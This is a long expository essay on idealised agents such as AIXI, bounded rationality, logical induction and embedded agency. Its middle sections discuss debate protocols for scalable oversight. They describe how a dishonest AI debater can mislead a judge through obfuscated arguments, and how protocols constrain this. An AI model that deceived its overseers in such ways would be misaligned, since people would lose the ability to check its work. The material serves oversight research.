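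Spielman and Teng changed the assumptions about the input but still counted every step, so their work doesn't justify assuming unlimited computing power. With unlimited computing power, checking every corner would have been as good as the simplex method, and they would have had nothing to explain. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every domain except toy ones, and that progress comes from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and shortcuts that make the search smaller. A model that assumes unlimited computing power leaves these out. AIXI Labs lists as an open question how limits on computation interact with a preference for simple hypotheses.

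Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. The comparison is fair, but thermodynamics became useful in engineering because it sets limits that apply to every engine. AIXI can similarly set an upper limit on what any agent can achieve on average under a given prior. A claim that AIXI would take a particular action is not a limit, so applying it to weaker agents requires a separate argument.

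### An unlimited prover and a limited verifier

Some of complexity theory's most useful idealised models pair a computationally unlimited machine with an ordinary one. In an interactive proof, for example, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier.

Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and the prover claims that two balls have different colours. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. A prover who can see a difference always knows whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

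Adi Shamir proved that this kind of questioning works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Solving them may take exponential time, but the verifier needs only polynomial time to check the answer. Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE.

The guarantee has two parts, soundness and completeness, and only soundness automatically carries over to real machines. Soundness means that a prover almost always fails to convince the verifier of a false claim. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computation, so it also holds for any weaker prover. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but doing so may take more computation than any real machine can do.

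*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes how later work on delegating computation led to proofs in which the honest prover, originally unlimited, needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. This is probably the best precedent for starting with an unlimited machine and limiting its computation afterwards. But the original model, unlike the AIXI equation, already included a limited verifier, and the central question was what the verifier could safely conclude.

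### Debate with unlimited debaters

Alignment researchers have applied this structure to supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. To study what debate could achieve in theory, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

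The power of the debate then depends on its length. With no statements, H has to answer alone, so it can handle only problems in P. With one statement, a debater can propose a solution for H to check, which covers NP. With two, an opponent can also point out a flaw in the solution. If the number of statements can grow as a power of the question's length, and both sides play perfectly, the answer to the question q is "yes" exactly when

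$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

This means the first debater has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater can make a further statement and still force a win. Formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 4 below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the second number is wrong, so he picks that half. Alice splits it again, and at least one of her new counts must be too high. After four splits she is claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime, and the judge can check that it is 3 × 5. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the debate takes only 100 splits. *Debate is efficient with your time*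 (2026) shows that, for any question such a debate can settle, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues stress that these results are only analogies. They tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, using a neural network judge that saw only six pixels of each picture. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. This shows that debate can help a weak judge on a simple task. People may do worse than the network, because they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues argue that above some level of skill in the judge, only the debaters' abilities limit the debate, but they leave open whether people reach that level.

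The assumption about the debaters caused trouble sooner. An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to a dishonest one even when the original question is easy. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and Bob runs a quick test that shows it is not. Alice then divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he cannot tell which without factoring the number, and that may take far more computing power than he has. With unlimited computing power, he would find the factor. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in early experiments with debate.

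### Limiting the honest debater

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted an honest prover to need only a feasible amount of computation. They could not reuse the earlier theory of interactive proofs, because the judge's most important resource is human judgement. They model this judgement as an oracle that answers questions such as "Does this study have an obvious flaw?" but whose workings nobody can inspect. IP = PSPACE holds for ordinary computation but need not hold when the computation can consult an oracle. The warning from Baker, Gill and Solovay therefore has a practical consequence here, which is that the method works with two competing provers but not with one.

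In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant regardless of T. Alice cannot hide a false claim the way she did with the factors, because every step is written out and simple enough for Bob to check.

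Real people disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the oracle's answers to be random. Suppose an AI system is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and Alice says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether the proportion is close enough to Alice's figure. The sample size does not depend on the length of the work. It grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. In the protocol as written, however, the sample is 192 × (150K)² × log 100, which is about 20 million judgements when K is 1. A version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants, but they are not small either.

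The protocol requires a written argument that people could check in full given enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements may be noisy but not systematically wrong. Because everything must be written down, the protocol loses the main advantage of the original debate, in which 100 splits could settle a claim about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the step in which Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example of the 600-digit number, Alice does not know where the factors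 are either, so she cannot reliably show that Bob's probabilities are wrong. Bob wins if neither side can find a flaw.

An honest Bob can do this with computing power comparable to Alice's. But this also makes the protocol harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Stability is hard to define correctly. The definition in an early version of the paper led to an error in the main theorem, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

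The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on the particular Alice he faces. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of stable problems. Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is wrong about at least one-sixth of the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding that error. Under the new rules, he can win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

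Li and colleagues call the sensitivity ρ. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. If Alice breaks down her claims d times, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1 in ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d attempts. With 99 papers or sub-claims at each of three levels, he needs about 64 attempts, while checking the claims one by one would mean checking 970,299. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question instead of on average.

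They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions and receiving their answers. To settle harder problems with debate, researchers will therefore have to assume something about how people reach their judgements. These protocols also still depend on those judgements being right.

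## Do these models leave out bounded agents such as humans?

The debate protocols treat human judgement as scarce, but AIXI has no such limits on its own thinking. There are two objections to starting from an agent like that. First, a definition of agency that only unlimited reasoners can meet excludes humans, the clearest example of general intelligence we have. Second, a theory of unlimited reasoners describes people poorly, and an AI system has to deal with people and learn from them. These objections need separate answers, because a good standard for agents can still be a bad description of people.

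The objection about definitions fails if taken literally. Hutter defines an agent as any system that interacts with an environment in cycles and chooses its actions by some policy. By this definition, people and thermostats are both agents, and AIXI is just the one with the highest value.

A more serious version of the objection is that no real agent can meet the standard AIXI sets. Russell and Subramanian complained in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI had taken perfect rationality as its foundation, which "imposes fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements". They were writing about programs, and before AIXI existed, but their complaint also applies to people, who need time to think too.

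### AIXI-tl exceeds its own limits

AIXI-tl exceeds its own time limit t, taking about 2^l times as long per cycle as its theorem allows the competing programs. Suppose a machine can perform 10¹² steps per cycle. Running AIXI-tl on it with l = 20 requires setting t to about a million steps, so the theorem covers only programs that use at most a millionth of the machine's time. With l = 40, t falls to about one step. A single good program given all 10¹² steps might do far better than AIXI-tl on the same machine, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

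### The best program instead of the best action

Russell and Subramanian looked for a standard that some program could always meet. They distinguish four kinds of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, as if working it out took no time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking, though in chess it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent first works out which calculations are worth doing, but this also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

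Their own proposal, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of actions. For a machine M and a set of possible environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

$$p_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(p,M,E)$$

where 𝓛_M is the set of programs that M can run, and V is the expected value of running p on M. The environment carries on while M is calculating, so V already includes the cost of slow thinking. In tournament chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected tournament result, even if nobody knows which.

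Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose that a quick reading takes 1 second and gives an average reward of 0.6, while a careful one takes 4 seconds and gives 0.9. The value of a reading is its average reward minus c for each second it takes. When c is 0.05, the quick reading has a value of 0.55 and the careful one 0.70, so the machine should read carefully. When c is 0.15, the values are 0.45 and 0.30, so it should read quickly. The two values are equal when c is 0.1.

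Deadlines can also change the ranking. In one of the paper's examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. The table shows the value of each when it runs alone.

| Running time | Deadline after 10 seconds | Deadline after 6 seconds | Deadline at a random moment within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
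| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

With the random deadline, the 5-second procedure finishes before the deadline half the time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three in order and acting on the best answer available at the deadline also has an expected value of 0.25. The procedure that gives the best answers is the best choice only when there is plenty of time, so an agent can get closer to the perfect answer and still perform worse.

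Bounded optimality still maximises expected value, but only over programs that a real machine can run. Finding the best program is usually very hard. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that this approach moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who may face the same difficulties. And although some program always meets the standard, most people probably don't, because anyone who thinks even slightly less well than a human brain allows falls short of it.

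### Human thinking as a use of limited resources

Some psychologists nevertheless use bounded optimality to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a heuristic, or mental shortcut, as resource-rational if it offers the best trade-off between the quality of its results and the effort it takes:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbf{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbf{E}[\text{cost}]\Big)$$

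H is the set of heuristics a person's brain can carry out, and u measures how good the result is. The cost covers the time and mental effort the person could have spent on something else. People don't have to solve this equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good heuristics for most everyday decisions.

One such heuristic is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In their example, a person chooses among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble's payoffs are all between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

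A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose each gamble is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10, and examining one costs $1.25 in time and effort. Someone who has a gamble worth $5 has a 50% chance that the next is better, and a better one is worth $2.50 more on average. The expected gain from examining another is $1.25, which equals the cost, so it makes sense to stop at the first gamble worth $5 or more. An agent that could examine gambles for free would look at all seven.

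Lieder and Griffiths review similar explanations for other apparent mistakes. For example, people may keep spending as their bank balance falls because attention takes effort, even if checking the balance is free. But people aren't always efficient. When judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

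Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present their approach as a research method, not a new standard for judging people. This caution is justified because the method lets researchers revise their assumed limits when a model's predictions fail. With enough freedom to choose the limits, researchers could make almost any behaviour look optimal, so a good fit is convincing only if there is independent evidence for the limits.

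### Reasoning without knowing all the consequences

Real reasoners can also be unsure about things that follow from what they already know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Most people who haven't calculated the digit would give this claim a probability of about 10%. But probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then in formal logic every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

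Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with one that a computable reasoner can meet. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Over time, a slow process of deduction proves more and more statements. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

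Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits, and a tenth of those digits are 7s. A trader who sells one share in each claim receives 30 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader's total profit would grow forever, so a logical inductor has to lower its price to about 10 cents. It can do this long before it can calculate the digits.

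Logical induction keeps the traditional idea that a rational person's beliefs shouldn't allow others to make a guaranteed profit from them, but it considers only traders with limited computing power. In the limit, a logical inductor's beliefs are also consistent, and it predicts at least as well as Solomonoff's universal prior, up to a constant. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm is impractical, that it may take extremely long to reach good probabilities, and that it doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires, both of which a psychologist or an engineer would need.

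Oesterheld and colleagues extend the idea from beliefs to decisions. Their example is an agent choosing between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Most people would take the 0.6, but standard decision theory gives no way to choose except calculating the digit, which is probably impossible in practice.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and consults a collection of rules, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They call these rules hypotheses, but they resemble AIXI-tl's candidate programs. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, has to meet two conditions. First, its own estimates can't be too high on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward it gets, then

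$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\;\le\;0$$

Second, if a rule keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent does, the agent has to keep testing the rule by taking the actions it recommends. The agent can keep rejecting the rule only if the total reward from those tests, minus the total the rule predicted for them, falls without limit.

Suppose the agent faces the same choice in every round, each time with a later digit. One rule is to take the certain reward, with a promised reward of 0.6. Following this rule always yields 0.6, so its record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6. Since the estimate can't be too high on average, the agent must earn 0.6 per round. Betting on unpredictable digits earns only 0.5, so the agent must take the certain reward almost every time. Another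 rule might be to bet on the digit, with a promised reward of 1. In tests, this rule falls short by 0.5 on average, so the agent can keep rejecting it as long as the agent still tests it occasionally.

AIXI-tl prevents exaggerated claims by requiring a proof, while a BRIA judges a rule by its track record. A BRIA could therefore come to rely on a skilled program whose value can't be proved, like the one AIXI-tl discards during set-up. But this works only because each reward arrives immediately and the agent considers only the current decision. In an environment with traps, an agent that has to keep testing rules it distrusts would eventually follow one into a trap.

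Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each rule bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that follows from its advice, so rules that overestimate their rewards lose money. Every rule also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n · i²) for rule number i in round n. Each rule's allowances add up to an unlimited total over time, so it can always save up for another test. But the allowances shrink, so rules that overestimate are tested less and less often.

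A BRIA also needs more time than it allows the rules it considers, though the excess is much smaller than AIXI-tl's. If the agent took no longer than the rules, one of them could run a copy of the agent, recommend an option that the agent was not going to choose, and promise the maximum reward. The agent could never test that rule. An agent that covers every rule within a given time limit must therefore exceed that limit, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. The comparison ignores constant factors, and a BRIA's guarantees hold only in the long run, so we can infer little from them about a person with a few decades to live. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can specify how an agent should best use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

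A learner with limited memory may also have to learn differently. AIXI permanently discards each hypothesis that fails, and its predictions become stable as it gains experience. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work on AIXI did not consider learning with limited capacity. An agent that is too small to store a complete solution may do best by constantly adapting, like a taxi driver who can remember the streets of only one district at a time. The paper defines a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting and proves that the agent's capacity limits its score. In its experiments, ordinary deep neural networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew larger.

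### A game that the better predictor loses

An ideal agent would not beat a human in every game of skill, which suggests that people are not simply weaker versions of such an agent. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses an example that Slepnev devised in 2011 and Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely and follows updateless decision theory, which roughly means that it acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance.

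The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it is an excellent predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because $1 is the most it can then earn. So the human writes 9 and gets $9. Writing 10 would be a mistake, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

The agent doesn't have to predict perfectly for this to work. Suppose it predicts the human's number correctly with probability p and writes 5 when it fails. Writing 9 then earns the human $9p on average, while writing 5 always earns $5, so writing 9 is better whenever p is more than about 56%.

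Commenters on the post disagreed about how surprising this is. One compared it to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A car with a rock on the accelerator will beat any driver who wants to live. Another commenter pointed out that the human would do equally well by writing 9 openly and leaving the room before the agent chose. This is the best explanation of the result, because it shows that the advantage comes from committing to a number, not from being less intelligent. A third asked why the agent doesn't turn itself into one that always writes 9. That would help only if the human knew about it, since both would get nothing if the human still wrote 9.

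The theory of BRIAs also leaves open who should win. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can learn to play almost any combination of strategies that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. In Slepnev's game neither player can guarantee more than $0, since the other might write 10. Two BRIAs could therefore settle near 9 and 1, 5 and 5, or 1 and 9.

Slepnev's example shows that a person can gain from a short argument about a stronger opponent without being able to predict it in detail. The example isn't specifically about AIXI, which treats the human as part of its environment. In repeated play, AIXI might write 5 against the human's 9 for a few rounds, giving up $1 each time, if it expected the human to switch to 5 eventually.

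Limits on memory can also change the outcome of a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If two unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, they betray each other throughout. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can reach an almost fully cooperative outcome. This holds even for large memories, as long as the limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. A model of unlimited players would therefore predict constant betrayal even where players with limited memory could cooperate.

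### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

An AI system that learns what people want by watching them has to decide which of their actions were mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual name for this kind of inference, often assumes that people act optimally apart from random errors. But people's errors follow patterns, so a system that makes this assumption can mistake a habit for a preference.

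Mindermann and Armstrong dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. If π is the person's policy, any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains the behaviour perfectly.

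Suppose that a chess player makes good moves most of the time but sometimes leaves her queen undefended. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she turns wants into moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Well, with some lapses |
| To lose | By choosing the moves that the player above would choose if she wanted to win |
| Nothing | By making these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |

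All four predict the same move in every position, so watching more games can't separate them. The player who wants to lose shows how general the problem is. For any planner p, one can define a reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Reversing both the planner and the reward function then leaves the behaviour unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as AIXI does. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, and show that this doesn't help. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, by applying p to R. From the policy, a few more instructions produce the planner that makes the same moves whatever the player wants. Call this planner p_π, and write 0 for a reward function that is zero everywhere. Then for every pair (p, R) that fits,

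$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

where c is the length of those few instructions. The explanation that the player wants nothing is therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. The same is true of the explanation that she wants to make exactly these moves.

The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify when she makes mistakes and how serious they are. If it were 1,000 bits longer, the universal prior would give it about 10³⁰¹ times less weight. Mindermann and Armstrong call the claim that it is longer a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. Their evidence is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as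 irrational.

Their result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on this conjecture. A short instruction can reverse both a planner and a reward function, so "she wants to win" and "she wants to lose" always have nearly the same complexity. Both results do assume a reasonable programming language for measuring complexity. In a contrived language, the correct explanation could be a single bit long, and the same weakness allows dogmatic priors.

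The mistake could be serious. Without further assumptions, whatever an AI system does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong reach these conclusions by assuming that the AI system already knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, so their proof is itself an example of unbounded analysis. But it is an impossibility result, so it also applies to real systems, which know less about the person.

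Resource-rational analysis might help by showing which apparent mistakes are sensible ways of saving effort. Mindermann and Armstrong mention this approach but expect it to be extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't. The earlier gambling example shows another difficulty. Someone who stops at the first gamble worth $5 may want as much money as possible but find it tiring to keep looking, or they may find looking easy but not want more than $5. An assistant that offered to examine the remaining gambles would help the first person but waste the second one's time.

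People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation, and that an AI system needs some of these too. They call these normative assumptions, because they include views about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. It is still an open question how few of them would be enough.

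### A standard or a description?

One can reply to both objections that an ideal is a standard, not a description of anybody. Hutter takes a similar view when he says that AIXI-tl is inferior to human thinking "only" in the computation time it needs, not in the quality of its outputs. He also says that separating efficient learning from efficient computation was one of the main insights that made his theory possible.

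This is a good answer to the complaint that AIXI excludes people, since an ideal can rank agents that fall short of it. But Hutter's claim about quality is too strong. AIXI-tl can discard a skilled program that lacks a short proof, and when a deadline can pass before an agent finishes thinking, its quality depends partly on its speed. AIXI is a reasonable standard for how much an agent could learn from its experience, but a poor one for comparing agents that have to act in time. Russell and Subramanian suspected that designs based on eventually finding the right answer might not be good starting points for designing bounded agents, though they said they hadn't proved it.

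The reply is a much weaker answer to the complaint that the theory describes people badly, because an AI system that works with people needs a description of them. But AIXI doesn't have to assume that people are rational. If a program can simulate a person, biases included, that program is among AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI could learn to predict the person without any theory of rationality. It also receives its reward as a number, so it never has to work out what anyone wants. A system meant to learn people's preferences from their behaviour does have to work this out, and Mindermann and Armstrong's proof shows that even perfect predictions of that behaviour would not be enough.

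## What goes wrong when the agent is part of its own world?

AIXI could learn to predict a person but not itself, because no program can simulate AIXI. This matters little if a Cartesian boundary separates the agent from its world, but people or other programs can read, copy or damage the code of an AI system on a physical computer. In 2014, Soares described two games that AIXI-tl would lose if it ran on a computer inside the world it acts in.

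### Games that depend on the agent's own code

Soares set the first, the Precommitment game, in Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots move, carry cargo and run programs. A robot's computer is part of the grid, so other robots can inspect its memory. The game has two cells. A robot named Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another named Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, the player scores the value of whatever the robots in the left cell are carrying.

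Omega is willing to swap cargo, but it lacks the computing power to simulate Rob and find out whether Rob will keep its side of the deal, so it checks the first eight registers, or memory slots, of Rob's computer for a particular program. That program drops Rob's cargo on the next step, waits, and may then load any other program. To win, Rob has to move right, put the program in those registers for Omega to inspect, drop its $1 cargo on the third step, pick up the $100 on the fourth and go home on the fifth.

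Soares supplied a short program that does this. AIXI-tl cannot, because it can write only to the register that holds the robot's next command. Soares let the game repeat, with Rob's memory preserved, so that a learning agent would have time to work out the rules. AIXI-tl still never gets the $100, however large it is and however long it trains.

The second game, HeatingUp, doesn't require reading code. If Rob and Omega both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If Rob exploits Omega while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets nothing. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Working out how to exploit Omega takes a lot of computation, which warms Rob's computer, and Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. A program that did very little computation and cooperated would get 2. AIXI-tl runs its whole list of candidate programs in every cycle and cannot suspend them, so it gets 1.

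A commenter suggested that Rob could compute heavily in every round and still cooperate most of the time, so Omega could not use the heat to predict Rob's move. If Rob cooperates with probability p, Omega expects 2p points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when p is above one half. With p = 0.6, Rob would average 2.4 points, more than it gets by not heating up. Soares replied that his Omega has openly committed to its rule and will not reconsider. AIXI-tl therefore loses to this Omega, but not necessarily to every wary opponent.

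Neither game contradicts AIXI-tl's optimality theorem. The theorem compares claims about reward in environments that respond only to the agent's actions, but Omega also responds to Rob's memory or temperature. Soares argues that the theorem does not cover an AIXI-tl that someone has built.

### Is the boundary to blame?

Several commenters thought the fault lay elsewhere. One proposed running AIXI-tl on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer. In each cycle, an outer program gives AIXI-tl the robot's memory as its percept and treats AIXI-tl's action as a new program for the robot. It saves a backup, runs the new program, and restores AIXI-tl. This is safe only if the new program is certain to finish and can't alter the backup. AIXI-tl could then give Omega the program Omega wants to see, since Omega doesn't care what that program loads after the trade.

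This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI-tl can never rewrite the robot's code. But the commenter conceded that the environment could interfere with the backup and that AIXI-tl still would not understand that it might die. Another commenter blamed the connection between AIXI-tl and the robot's body, arguing that no program can win if the connection does not let it make the winning move. Soares answered that AIXI-tl loses its guarantee whichever way it is connected. It fails games like this one if its actions cannot change its own code. If they can, it may stop being AIXI-tl after one step, and Hutter's proofs do not apply to whatever replaces it.

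Another objection was that Soares's winning program had an unfair advantage because its writer knew the rules. An agent without that knowledge would probably ruin its own code long before it learned what Omega wanted. Soares accepted that his program was hardly a rational agent, and that no agent could win the first time it saw the game. Missing knowledge explains why AIXI-tl loses at first, but not why it would still lose after a million games. But Soares offered no general learner that wins, only the intuition that an ideal agent should eventually learn to. An agent that experiments on its own code also risks the same kind of irreversible mistakes that defeat AIXI elsewhere.

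The longest argument was about what Solomonoff induction can learn. One commenter pointed out that a hypothesis can simulate a room containing a computer that behaves much like AIXI. With enough evidence, AIXI should give such hypotheses a high weight, and they would predict that cutting the computer's output cable ends its influence.

Soares agreed that AIXI could notice a machine like itself and learn what happens when someone changes it. But he said AIXI would never identify itself with that machine. The AIXI equation selects every future action by taking a maximum, and no term allows for something else choosing it. AIXI therefore plans as if it will go on choosing well after the machine has been altered. Soares said AIXI-tl would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code. The commenter eventually accepted this. A hypothesis can simulate everything up to the agent's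 input, but it always receives the next action from outside.

AIXI can partly get around this because it considers hypotheses in which the agent's actions have no effect after a certain event and a computable successor acts instead. This is roughly what self-modification looks like from outside. But AIXI has no reason to believe these hypotheses before the event. Suppose that in one hypothesis, rewriting the computer's memory is harmless. A second hypothesis, which takes 20 more bits to specify, adds that the agent's actions have no effect afterwards. Until someone rewrites the memory, both fit the history equally well, and the second has about a millionth of the weight of the first. AIXI gets evidence for the second only after the rewrite, when it may be too late to use it.

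One commenter objected to calling any of this a failure, since an agent that cannot improve its own code may be safer than one that can. But this is less reassuring because AIXI-tl is also not designed to avoid changing its code.

### Playing against a copy

A copy of the agent can cause trouble without anyone touching the original. Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its exact copy, for these rewards:

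| Agent's move | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If the agent treats the copy as independent, it assigns some fixed probability p to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is 1 more whatever p is. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

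But identical deterministic programs with identical inputs always make the same choice, so one player can never cooperate while the other defects. Cooperating can be better even when the programs are only roughly alike. If their choices match with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above three-quarters.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses this game to contrast two theories of choice. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also treats the action as evidence about the copy's choice, so it recommends cooperating.

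AIXI learns nothing about the copy from its own choice, because it revises its weights only when it receives a percept. It might still learn to cooperate in repeated play. A hypothesis receives AIXI's action before it outputs a percept, so one very short hypothesis is that the other player always makes the same move as AIXI. If both players have defected so far, this hypothesis fits the history as well as the hypothesis that the other player always defects.

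Suppose these are the only two hypotheses left and n rounds remain. If the agent tries cooperating, it loses 1 point if the other player always defects and gains n points if the other player repeats the agent's moves. Trying is worthwhile if the second hypothesis's weight is above 1/(n + 1), which is 1% with 99 rounds left. An exact copy would try cooperating in the same round, and both would see it succeed. If the weight is lower, both keep defecting and never find out which hypothesis is true.

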